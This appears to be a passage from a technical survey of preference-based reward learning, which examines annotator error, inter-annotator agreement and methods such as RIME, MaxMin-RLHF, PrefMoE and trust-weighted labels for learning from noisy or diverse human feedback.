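Better pay and training would reduce slips, such as pressing the wrong key or looking away, and asking more people would reduce the effect of slips on the majority's choice. If each of 50 people independently chose the wrong clip 30% of the time, the majority would fail to choose the right one on only about one pair in 400. Random slips therefore can't explain why a majority of 50 disagreed with the oracle on a quarter or more of Walker's first clips.

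Paying labellers more can't give them information that the clip doesn't contain. The oracle has access to exact joint positions and rewards, while a person sees a second or two of video. Some labellers mistook a hovering robot hand for one holding an object because they couldn't see the scene well enough, and OpenAI added white lines to give them a better view. In the van example, even an expert would have to guess if the clip didn't show the destination.

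When people's labels differ from an oracle's because they read the task differently, training can reduce the difference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this on the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught ten people to add up rewards, taught ten others to calculate regret, and gave a third group of ten neither lesson. Both lessons made people's answers fit the intended model better. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret.

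Training people to label like an oracle may not lead to better reward models. The people who had learned to add up rewards gave labels closer to the oracle's rule, but reward models fitted to those labels led to good driving less often than models fitted to the untrained group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model, which can't always determine the reward from such comparisons. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

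Disagreement with the oracle is hardest to deal with when the labeller has a different goal, because the labeller has made no mistake. A labeller may understand that the benchmark rewards forward speed and still prefer a robot that walks on two legs. Training can persuade the labeller to apply the researcher's instructions instead, which is reasonable if the researcher's goal is the one that counts. But if the robot is supposed to serve the labeller, this training removes the information that the comparisons were meant to collect.

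### Asking about what the teacher neglected

People also attend to some parts of a task more than others. Someone who shows a robot arm how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop without noticing how close the arm comes to a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses preference questions to fill the gaps this leaves.

Their robot first learns a reward from demonstrations, as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the laptop. A method from the group's earlier work then sorts the features into those the teacher handled well, those the teacher neglected, and those that don't matter for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the weights of the well-handled features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights close to zero.

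After that, the robot chooses the pair of clips whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the clips differ mainly in those. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. To interpret the answer, it uses

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\,(\phi_l(A)-\phi_l(B))\big)},$$

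where $\phi_l(A)$ is the total of feature $l$ over clip A, $w_l$ is its weight, and $\beta_l$ is the attention that the person pays to it. When the robot has asked about the distance to the person, it sets $\beta_l$ to zero for everything else.

Suppose clip A keeps the coffee well away from the person but brings it so close to the laptop that clip B has the higher return. Someone who follows the robot's request picks A, although an oracle would pick B. An ordinary reward model would learn from the choice of A that the laptop hardly matters. With the attention term, the robot treats the answer as information about one feature, so the label does no harm.

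In simulations, the adjusted beliefs raised the reward of the robot's chosen behaviour by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard question selection. The requests for attention were less reliable. When the simulated teacher had neglected only one feature, the requests improved results at first but later worsened them, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

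Twelve people then tried the method, answering ten questions in each session. The adjusted beliefs and the requests each improved the result significantly, and they worked better together. People also found the questions easier when they knew which feature to look at, although one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the rest. Merker and colleagues told the participants the robot's objectives and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore supports the questions, but it doesn't test what happens when the robot misjudges what the teacher neglected.

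### Language models have no oracle

When annotators compare two chatbot replies to the same request, there is usually no hand-written reward to determine the correct label. The error rate against an oracle is then undefined, so researchers report how often annotators agree with each other. The dispute about regret matters less here because annotators usually compare single replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the two accounts largely coincide in that case.

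Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Many studies therefore use Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when chatbots should use what they know about a user's preferences, contains an extreme case. On one question, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but both gave the same answer almost always, so chance alone predicted 97.77%. Kappa was −0.01. On another question they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985.

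Published figures for agreement between people have risen over the years. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of human ratings of chatbot replies, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.890 on more than 40,000 comparisons. *TaP* (2025) reports raw agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs of replies and compares this with an older range of 60 to 75%.

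Part of the rise comes from filtering. Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers for each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. They list this filtering, stricter recruitment and quality control among the reasons for the high kappa. If five people chose between two replies by tossing coins, at least three of them would always give the same answer, so keeping the three most similar answers would produce perfect agreement. The effect in *HelpSteer3-Preference* must be much weaker, because there were six possible answers and often fewer than five people, but it still raises kappa.

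Asking the same person twice avoids this problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

If each person had a fixed preference and reported it wrongly with probability $e$, the two answers would agree with probability

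$$(1-e)^2 + e^2.$$

Setting this to 0.68 gives $e = 0.2$, so even a reward model that represented everyone's preferences perfectly would match only 80% of the labels. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, some people may have changed their answer to a tie, and errors were clearly more common on close pairs.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

The calculation also assumes that people have a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt this for many questions about values. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Similarly, an annotator who must rate a routine greeting may have no view and pick something to finish the task. Other annotators form a preference on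 the spot, and it changes with the wording or the order of the replies.

Repeating a question can expose such answers, but not a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This person gives the same answers every time and would agree with anyone who reads the word the same way. If the researchers wanted to measure emotional support, all of these annotators could be wrong.

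Shared biases can also raise agreement between annotators without making their labels more accurate. If most annotators prefer the more confident of two replies, they will agree more often whether or not that reply is correct. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites earlier findings that style and flattery influence people's judgements substantially. When its own annotators explained their choices, they mentioned style in only 5.9% of cases and flattery in 1.4%. This may mean that their instructions worked, but people don't always know, or admit, that a confident tone influenced them.

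The Walker experiment shows that agreement among labelers can be a poor guide to how well their labels train agents. In the first round, the 50 people agreed little (kappa was about 0.1), but their labels trained better agents than the oracle's did. By the last round kappa had risen to 0.45, and soon afterwards the crowd's agents fell behind the oracle's. Metcalf and colleagues also trained agents for one round on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random.

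| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Pairs with little agreement made poor training data. But selecting pairs with high agreement was worse than choosing at random on two tasks, and its advantage on the Run task was within the normal variation between runs. People probably agree most where one clip is obviously better, so a reward model trained only on those pairs learns little about finer differences.

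Filtering out annotators instead of pairs can change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from data on harmful content, the majority label flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. If inconsistency were random, removing those annotators would mainly make the majorities clearer. The flips suggest that inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction, so filtering them out removes some of their views along with their errors.

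For language models, there is less direct evidence of what faulty labels do to the reward model. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build large sets of preference data, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Suppose half of the annotators prefer detailed replies and half prefer short ones. Their labels cancel out, so length no longer predicts which reply wins. If replies with bullet points happen to win 55% of the time, bullet points are the best remaining predictor, and the model learns to reward them even if none of the annotators cared about them.

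## Learning from a hundred inconsistent annotators

Collecting thousands of labels usually means hiring many people, some careful and some careless. Xue and colleagues see existing methods as limited by their need for accurate oracle labels, so they designed a reward model for labels of mixed quality. They tested it with 100 simulated annotators.

### A hundred scripted teachers

Each annotator is a copy of B-Pref's scripted teacher with its own settings, which a program draws at random.

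| Setting | Range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 1, 5 or infinite | how reliably the annotator picks the clip with the higher return |
| $\gamma$ | 0.8 to 1 | short-sightedness |
| $\epsilon$ | 0 to 0.2 | the share of answers that the program reverses |
| $\delta_{\text{equal}}$ | 0 to 0.2 | the largest difference in return that counts as a tie |

In each labelling session, the agent gets labels for 256 pairs, and every annotator is equally likely to be the one who answers. The most short-sighted annotators judge a 50-step clip mainly by its last four steps. Ties are rare because the threshold for a tie is at most 0.2 points, compared with 2 points in the earlier B-Pref example. The crowd therefore gives few of the "equally good" answers that seemed to help PEBBLE on Quadruped.

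Suppose one clip's return is higher by 1, and ignore short-sightedness. An annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks the better clip 73% of the time, one with $\beta = 5$ picks it 99% of the time, and one with infinite $\beta$ always picks it. If the three values are equally common, the average is 91%. The program then reverses a tenth of the answers on average, which lowers the share of correct answers to 83%. For a pair with a very large difference in return, that share is 90%.

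With these labels, PEBBLE's score on Walker fell from about 1,000 with an oracle to roughly half that, and on Quadruped it didn't learn a usable policy. The loss on Walker is much larger than the 11% that Metcalf and colleagues measured with a tenth of the labels reversed. Their figure is an average over all of training, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the crowd also combines several faults that B-Pref tested one at a time.

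### A penalty on detail

An ordinary reward model maps a state and an action directly to a number. Xue and colleagues add a random step in between. A neural network called the encoder takes the state and action and computes the mean and spread of a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The program draws a random point $z$ from this distribution, and a second network, the decoder, turns it into a reward.

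Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{labels}} + \varphi\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\big].$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it measures the distance from the standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. In one dimension, a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is at a distance of

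$$\tfrac12\left(m^2 + v - 1 - \log v\right).$$

With a variance of 1, a mean of 1 gives a distance of 0.5 and a mean of 2 gives a distance of 2.

The standard Gaussian stays the same throughout training, even though the labels contradict each other and the agent's behaviour keeps changing. It gives the reward model a fixed reference point, which should keep the rewards from fluctuating. Xue and colleagues also prove that the average distance is an upper bound on the mutual information between the input and $z$, which measures how much $z$ reveals about the state and action it came from. Penalising this distance therefore makes the reward model discard detail about the input.

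Researchers normally give such a penalty a small weight so that it doesn't outweigh the labels. Here the weight, $\varphi$, is 100. A reward model that ignored its input would have a penalty of zero and a loss of 0.69 on the labels, the same as for guessing. To do better overall, a model must keep the average distance below 0.69/100, or about 0.007. In one dimension with a variance of 1, the means can then lie only about 0.12 from zero, so a single draw of $z$ carries almost no information about the step it came from.

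Small differences add up over a whole clip, though. Suppose each of the 50 steps in a good clip has a mean of 0.12, each of the 50 steps in a bad clip has a mean of −0.12, and the decoder passes $z$ on unchanged. The good clip then gets the higher return in nearly nine draws out of ten, so the model can learn which clip is better but can't become certain. This may be why the penalty helps, since a wrong label distorts a reward model most when the model is confident about the pair.

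### Weighting the ensemble

Xue and colleagues train several of these reward models and combine their outputs. Christiano and colleagues took a plain average, but here each model gets a weight for each state and action. If $d_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s distribution and the standard Gaussian, the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}.$$

The idea is that a model that has learned nothing about an input tends to output something close to the standard Gaussian, so a larger distance indicates more confidence. With two models at distances of 1 and 2, the weights are

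$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2} = \frac{2.72}{10.11} = 0.27 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^2}{e^1+e^2} = \frac{7.39}{10.11} = 0.73.$$

If the first model predicts a reward of 0.2 and the second −0.4, the combined reward is −0.24, while a plain average would give −0.10.

Such a strong penalty seems to undermine this weighting. If distances average less than 0.007, the weights will usually be almost equal. For example, distances of 0 and 0.01 give weights of 0.4975 and 0.5025. The weighting can only matter for inputs where a model is much further from the Gaussian than usual. Those inputs may well be absent from the labelled clips, because training applies the penalty only to those clips. A large distance there could come from poor extrapolation rather than from anything the model learned, and the formula would then give the most weight to the model with the most extreme extrapolation.

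### Six tasks and three ablations

The new reward model recovered most of the performance PEBBLE had lost. On Walker and Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, agents trained on the crowd's labels did almost as well as PEBBLE with an oracle. On Quadruped, they did nearly as well as possible. In the robot-arm tasks, performance on Button Press and Hammer almost returned to the oracle's level, while Sweep Into showed a smaller recovery. Xue and colleagues averaged each result over five runs.

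They then changed one part of the method at a time. The strength of the penalty, $\varphi$, mattered a great deal. On Cheetah, the score rose from about 200 with $\varphi = 1$ to 400 with $\varphi = 10$ and nearly 600 with $\varphi = 100$. All six tasks showed the same trend. Since 100 was the largest value they tried, the best value may be higher.

A stronger penalty also narrowed the range of the predicted rewards on Cheetah, which ran from −0.5 to 0 instead of −0.6 to 0.15. Xue and colleagues think the narrower range makes the rewards more accurate and stable. It can't be the whole explanation, because a difference of 0.5 per step can still add up to a gap of 25 between two 50-step clips, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability close to 1 at much smaller gaps.

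On Walker, performance clearly dropped with a single reward model, and training was much less stable with a plain average of several models than with the weighted average. This supports the weighting despite the arithmetic above, but the evidence comes from one task.

The last test varied the number of annotators on Cheetah. With one annotator, the new reward model did only slightly better than PEBBLE, and both did worse than PEBBLE with an oracle. With ten annotators the improvement was obvious, and with 100 it was large. Xue and colleagues conclude that their method suits diverse preferences.

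That conclusion is doubtful, because the reward model's training data doesn't include who gave which label. If the program draws a new annotator for every pair, 100 annotators produce exactly the same kind of data as one teacher with their average error rates. In the example above, this teacher would pick the better clip 83% of the time. A single annotator drawn at random might be nearly perfect or make many mistakes, so the test may have compared error rates instead of diversity. Adding a single annotator with the crowd's average settings would have settled which it was.

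### One goal for everyone

The simulated annotators also differ less than the word "diverse" suggests, because all 100 compute their answers from the same ground-truth reward. Some are careless and some are short-sighted, but none favours a Walker that moves slowly or on both legs. Xue and colleagues motivate their work partly with adversarial labels, yet none of their annotators is designed to prefer the worse clip, and none has more than a fifth of its answers reversed. They do say that they aim to stabilise reward learning and that capturing different intentions is a separate problem.

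The experiments show that PEBBLE can recover from a certain mixture of labeling errors, but not that it can learn from people who disagree. Xue and colleagues compare PEBBLE trained on oracle labels, PEBBLE trained on crowd labels, and their own method trained on crowd labels. They don't test their own method on oracle labels. If it also outperformed PEBBLE there, part of its gain would come from a generally better reward model rather than from correcting for errors.

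The number of labels is another concern. The paper gives the size of a labelling session but not the total. Cheng and colleagues, who developed a rival method, estimate that the paper's method needs about 100 times as many labels as they used in their own experiments. A task that needs 1,000 labels with their method would then need 100,000, or about 110 hours of work at four seconds an answer. Random errors also matter less with so many labels, so success at that scale would be little evidence that the method works for a project that can collect only 1,000.

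### Errors and disagreements look alike

Suppose 100 people compare two clips of the table-clearing robot. In one clip the robot works fast and knocks the glasses together, and in the other it is slow and gentle. Eighty people choose the fast clip and 20 choose the gentle one. One explanation is that everybody wants speed and each person has a 20% chance of answering wrongly. Another is that nobody made a mistake and 20 people care more about their glasses than about speed.

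An ordinary reward model learns the same reward gap in both cases, $\log(80/20)$, or 1.39, in favour of the fast clip. More labels would make this ranking more certain, which is good if the 20 answers were mistakes. But if they were sincere, the robot would become more certain to ignore the preferences of a fifth of the people it works for.

Telling the two cases apart requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave them. Careless people would each choose the gentle clip in about one comparison out of five. People who care about glasses would choose it nearly every time, and the others almost never. The method of Xue and colleagues uses only the crowd's pooled labels, which don't contain this pattern.

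### When one reward can't fit everyone

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, studied disagreement about goals in language models. They assume that the population consists of groups, each with its own reward function. Pooling the labels then trains the reward model on an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how many labels each group gave. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that

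$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi^*_u \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\phi^*$ are the weights that fit everybody's labels together, $\phi^*_u$ are the weights that fit group $u$ alone, and $\eta_u$ is that group's share of the labels. $D$ limits the size of the features, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are (not the error rate from before). For equally distinctive groups, the minimum mismatch is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the labels as for one with 90%. From this the paper derives a minimum loss for each group when a language model trains on the shared reward, which it calls an impossibility result. The loss remains even with unlimited, error-free labels.

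They also measured the effect on two groups of annotators with opposing tastes, simulated by the language model GPT-4. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurred at a ratio of only two to one, where the reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance.

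Their remedy first sorts people into groups. It trains one reward model per group, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their answers, retrains the models on the new groups, and repeats. After four rounds it had sorted all the simulated users correctly. It then trains the language model to raise the return of whichever group is worst off at that point. On one of three datasets, by the minority group's preferences, the resulting model beat the starting model 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a single reward at a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority. Each figure comes from only about 50 prompts, so its standard error is around 7 percentage points, but the other two datasets showed a difference in the same direction.

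This approach treats every group's answers as sincere, which is a poor assumption when the crowd contains bad annotators. If some people consistently chose the worse clip, the program would put them in a group of their own and try to optimize for that group's preferences.

### Several rewards in one network

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of simulated robots to use labels from real crowds. It used labels from 100 annotators for walking and maze tasks and from ten annotators for a robot arm. The agents learned from fixed collections of behaviour and labels, so they couldn't gather new experience.

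They assume that annotators judge by different criteria, for example stability or speed, and that one reward model would have to average them. Their network therefore contains four sub-networks, each of which predicts its own reward. Another part, the router, looks at the clip $\sigma$ and gives each sub-network a weight $g_k(\sigma)$. The reward at step $t$ is

$$\hat r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r^{\,k}_t(\sigma).$$

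A small extra penalty keeps the router from sending everything to one sub-network. The table compares this network with a version that has only one sub-network, and each score is an average over the tasks in a group. Walking and maze scores are on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level, and arm scores are success rates.

| Tasks | One sub-network | Four sub-networks |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (6) | 77.4 | 84.3 |
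| Mazes (2) | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm (5) | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The advantage for the robot arm is too small to mean much, and on opening a door the larger network did worse, with 74.7% against 80.8%. Yuan and colleagues explain that annotators mostly agree on what a successful door-opening looks like, so separate criteria don't help. They give the same explanation for the easier maze, where they write that the single sub-network was slightly better. However, their results table shows the four sub-networks ahead on that maze, with 65.1 against 60.4.

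The best evidence for their account comes from varying the number of annotators while keeping the number of labelled pairs the same. With ten annotators, the network with one sub-network and the network with four did about equally well on the walking tasks. With 100, performance fell sharply for the network with one sub-network but hardly fell for the one with four.

However, the router's input is only the clip, with no information about who judged it. If two people disagree about the same pair, both labels train the same mixture of sub-networks, and the agent receives one reward. The network can apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but it can't represent two people's conflicting preferences about the same behaviour.

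Another result suggests that the benefit isn't specific to disagreement. When Yuan and colleagues reversed a further 30% of the labels at random, the four sub-networks kept 88% of their score and the single one kept 74%. Random reversals contain no second criterion for a sub-network to learn. The larger network may be less affected by contradictory labels of any kind, perhaps because it combines several predictions as an ensemble does. The labels came from real people, but the scores came from the benchmarks' own rewards, so the study can't show whether the annotators would have liked the results.

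### A trust score for each annotator

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, from January 2026, makes the opposite assumption. It supposes that everyone is judging by the same reward and that some people are unreliable or even hostile. Unlike the method of Xue and colleagues, it uses the record of who gave each label. Annotator $k$ gets a trust score $\alpha_k$, which enters the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_k(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

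The program learns the trust scores together with the reward model. Suppose the predicted return of clip 1 is 1 higher than that of clip 2. An annotator with a trust score of 1 should then prefer clip 1 with a probability of 0.73, one with a score of 0 with a probability of 0.5, and one with a score of −1 with a probability of 0.27. A negative score therefore reverses that annotator's answers, so a vote for clip 2 counts as evidence for clip 1.

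Reversing the sign of every trust score and of the whole reward function leaves all the formula's predictions unchanged. Even with unlimited data, the labels alone therefore cannot distinguish three honest annotators and one liar from three liars and one honest annotator. The program breaks the tie by starting every annotator with a small positive trust score, so the majority tends to decide what counts as honest.

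With three reliable simulated annotators and one who systematically favoured the worse clip, the method performed close to training on the true reward in Sweep Into, while PEBBLE failed. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, the method still clearly beat PEBBLE in Sweep Into but was only slightly better than the method of Cheng and colleagues. On Cheetah, with the same mix of annotators, it did about as well as PEBBLE. A further experiment on Walker, where the maximum score is about 1,000, varied the mixture of five annotators and the number of labels.

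| Reliable | Random | Hostile | 500 labels | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 891 | 924 | 938 | 943 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 660 | 574 | 948 | 954 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 65 | 112 | 945 | 954 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 381 | 272 | 314 | 942 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 197 | 197 | 829 | 66 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 17 | 14 |

Training failed at every label budget when most annotators were hostile, as expected from the symmetry. With three reliable annotators and two hostile ones, the agent needed 5,000 labels before it could walk well. In the second-to-last row, the score drops sharply at 10,000 labels even though reliable annotators outnumber the single hostile one. The paper attributes such drops to early mistakes in the reward model, which lead the agent to collect unhelpful clips.

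The program needs labels from each annotator to estimate how reliable that person is. If 100 annotators split 2,000 labels evenly, it would have only 20 labels from each. These experiments never had more than five annotators.

A more basic problem arises when annotators don't share a goal. The people who wanted the robot to be gentle with their glasses would look like hostile annotators whenever speed and gentleness conflicted. If that happened in most comparisons, the program could give them negative scores and count their votes for the gentle clip as votes for the fast one. The paper argues that people rarely want different things from a robot in common control tasks. That is reasonable for opening a door but less so for working in somebody's kitchen.

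### How much more annotators help

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, asked how well any algorithm could do with several imperfect annotators. Their work is purely theoretical. In each of $K$ attempts, the agent's behaviour competes with that of a fixed reference policy, and $M$ annotators all judge the same pair. There is one ideal oracle, which here follows a formula such as Bradley–Terry and so isn't free of chance. Let $p^*_k$ be the probability that this oracle prefers the agent's behaviour in attempt $k$, and $p^m_k$ the probability that annotator $m$ does. Each annotator may deviate from the oracle by a limited total amount:

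$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lvert p^m_k - p^*_k\rvert \le \omega.$$

They measure performance by regret, in a different sense from the regret of a single clip. For each attempt, they take the best policy's probability of beating the reference, subtract that of the agent's current policy, and add up the differences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that the agent knows how its environment works, their algorithm has a regret of at most

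$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega.$$

They also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. With 10,000 attempts, the first term is 100 for one annotator and 10 for a hundred. Adding annotators doesn't shrink the second term. With a hundred annotators, the second term is larger than the first once $\omega$ exceeds 10, an average deviation of only 0.1 percentage points per attempt.

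Treating the labels as unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools them has a regret of about $\omega\sqrt K$. With $\omega = 10$ this comes to 1,000, compared with about 20 for their own algorithm, which gives less weight to highly uncertain comparisons.

The proof that $\omega$ is unavoidable uses an example in which an agent has two options, and one beats the reference more often than the other by $\omega/K$. All the annotators answer by tossing coins. Their deviation stays within the limit, but the agent can't learn from their answers which option is better. It has to guess, so it loses $\omega/K$ on about half of its $K$ attempts, or about $\omega/2$ in total.

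This worst case is too pessimistic for Xue and colleagues' crowd of annotators. Reversing a tenth of the answers at random produces a large $\omega$, but the better clip still wins most of the votes, so additional labels help. The bound is more relevant when everyone makes the same mistake, as happened when people labelled clips of OpenAI's hovering robot hand. Shi and colleagues' definition of regret requires a single ideal oracle, so they leave the case of people with different goals to future work.

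## Detecting and reversing wrong labels

A trust score requires a record of who gave each label and many labels from each person. Many projects have only one teacher, or a pool of anonymous labels. RIME, a 2024 method from Cheng and colleagues, can work with such data because it evaluates each label separately. It compares each label with the reward model's prediction, leaves out labels the model gives a low probability, and reverses the least probable ones.

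### Why improbable labels are suspect

RIME relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Suppose a tenth of the labels for the table-clearing robot are wrong. Early in training, the reward model has probably learned that the clip with the cleaner table usually wins, because most labels fit that pattern, but it hasn't yet memorised the few labels that contradict it. At that stage wrong labels tend to have a higher loss than correct ones, so a program can use the loss to tell them apart.

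How suspicious an improbable label is depends on the model as well as the teacher. Suppose that on a certain kind of pair, the reward model picks the better clip with probability $m$, and the teacher errs with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the model. If a label contradicts the model, the probability that the label is wrong is

$$\frac{m\,\epsilon}{m\,\epsilon + (1-m)(1-\epsilon)}.$$

If the teacher's error rate is 10%, a label that contradicts the reward model has a 92% chance of being wrong when the model is right 99% of the time, 50% when it is right 90% of the time, and 21% when it is right 70% of the time. A contradicting label is therefore more likely to be wrong than right only if the model is more accurate than the teacher. This is possible because the model combines many labels, but it is unlikely at the start of training or on behaviour that no earlier clip contains.

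### Two thresholds

For any label that isn't a tie, RIME measures surprise by the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's answer. Each time the program updates the reward model, it sorts all the stored labels as follows:

- It keeps a label if the loss is below a moving threshold, $\tau_{\text{lower}}$.
- It reverses a label if the loss is above $3\ln 10$, or 6.9, which means that $P$ is below 0.001.
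- It leaves out the labels in between, though they can return at a later update.

The moving threshold comes from a theorem. Assume that no correct label has a loss above $\rho$. Then the loss on every wrong label is at least

$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If the loss on the correct answer is at most $\rho$, the model gives that answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the wrong answer has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the bound on the wrong answer's loss.

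RIME's base threshold is $-\ln\rho + \alpha\rho$, where $\alpha$ is 0.5. Nobody knows which labels are correct, so the program sets $\rho$ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the last update. If that loss was 0.1, the base threshold is $2.303 + 0.05$, or about 2.35. The program keeps a label if the model gave it a probability above roughly 0.095, so it can keep a label that contradicts the model's prediction if the predicted gap in return is less than about 2.25.

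The theorem guarantees a clean separation between wrong and correct labels only if the model already agrees with every correct label, which is a strong assumption. The bound for wrong labels must lie above $\rho$, which requires $\rho$ to be below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A loss below 0.69 means that the model gives the correct answer a probability above one half. If the model gives just one correct label a probability of 0.2, $\rho$ is at least 1.61 and the bound for wrong labels falls to 0.22 or less, so the two ranges overlap.

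### Allowing for new behaviour

A label can also be improbable because the clips show something new. Cheng and colleagues therefore add an allowance to the base threshold:

$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, which tends to rise when unfamiliar clips arrive. The factor $\beta$ falls from 3 to 1 over roughly the first third of the reward model's training on Walker. If $s$ is 0.5 in the example above, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85, so the lowest acceptable probability rises from about 0.02 to 0.06.

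This allowance is the same for every label, old or new. Cheng and colleagues also tried making it larger for pairs on which the three reward models disagreed. That worked less well on Walker, possibly because the allowance varied widely with each new batch and let in too many new labels.

Before the first labels arrive, RIME has nothing to judge them by, so it gives the reward model a warm start. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, it trains the model to predict the exploration reward, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and then keeps the model for the main training. This reduces the fall in performance after exploration, but the model is an odd basis for judging labels, because it has learned to give high rewards to unfamiliar positions and has learned nothing about the task. RIME therefore keeps the whole first batch of labels by setting $\rho$ to infinity, which makes the threshold infinite.

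By the end of training, the filter is much stricter. With 30% of labels wrong, the moving threshold settled at 0.972 on Walker and 0.711 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.49. On Button Press, RIME ended up keeping almost only labels that agreed with its own ranking of the two clips.

### Results by error rate

Cheng and colleagues used B-Pref's Mistake teacher, so the errors were uniform noise. The table shows how scores changed as they raised the error rate without adding labels. Scores are returns for the walking robots (maximum about 1,000) and success rates for the arm, averaged over five runs.

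| Task and labels | Algorithm | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| | RIME | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| | RIME | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

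RIME's advantage was largest at a 20% error rate. At 30%, it scored below PEBBLE on two tasks, slightly on Quadruped and by a wide margin on Hammer. Doubling the number of labels at the 30% error rate raised RIME's score from 493 to 741 on Walker, from 117 to 301 on Quadruped, and from 39% to 80% on Button Press. PEBBLE also improved on Walker, but its score on Button Press rose only from 18% to 22%.

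In the main comparison, all algorithms got twice as many labels at error rates of 20% and above, and on Hammer four times as many at 30%. It included three extensions of PEBBLE, called SURF, RUNE and MRN, that other groups had designed to learn from fewer labels. These are the averages over five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each:

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
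| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
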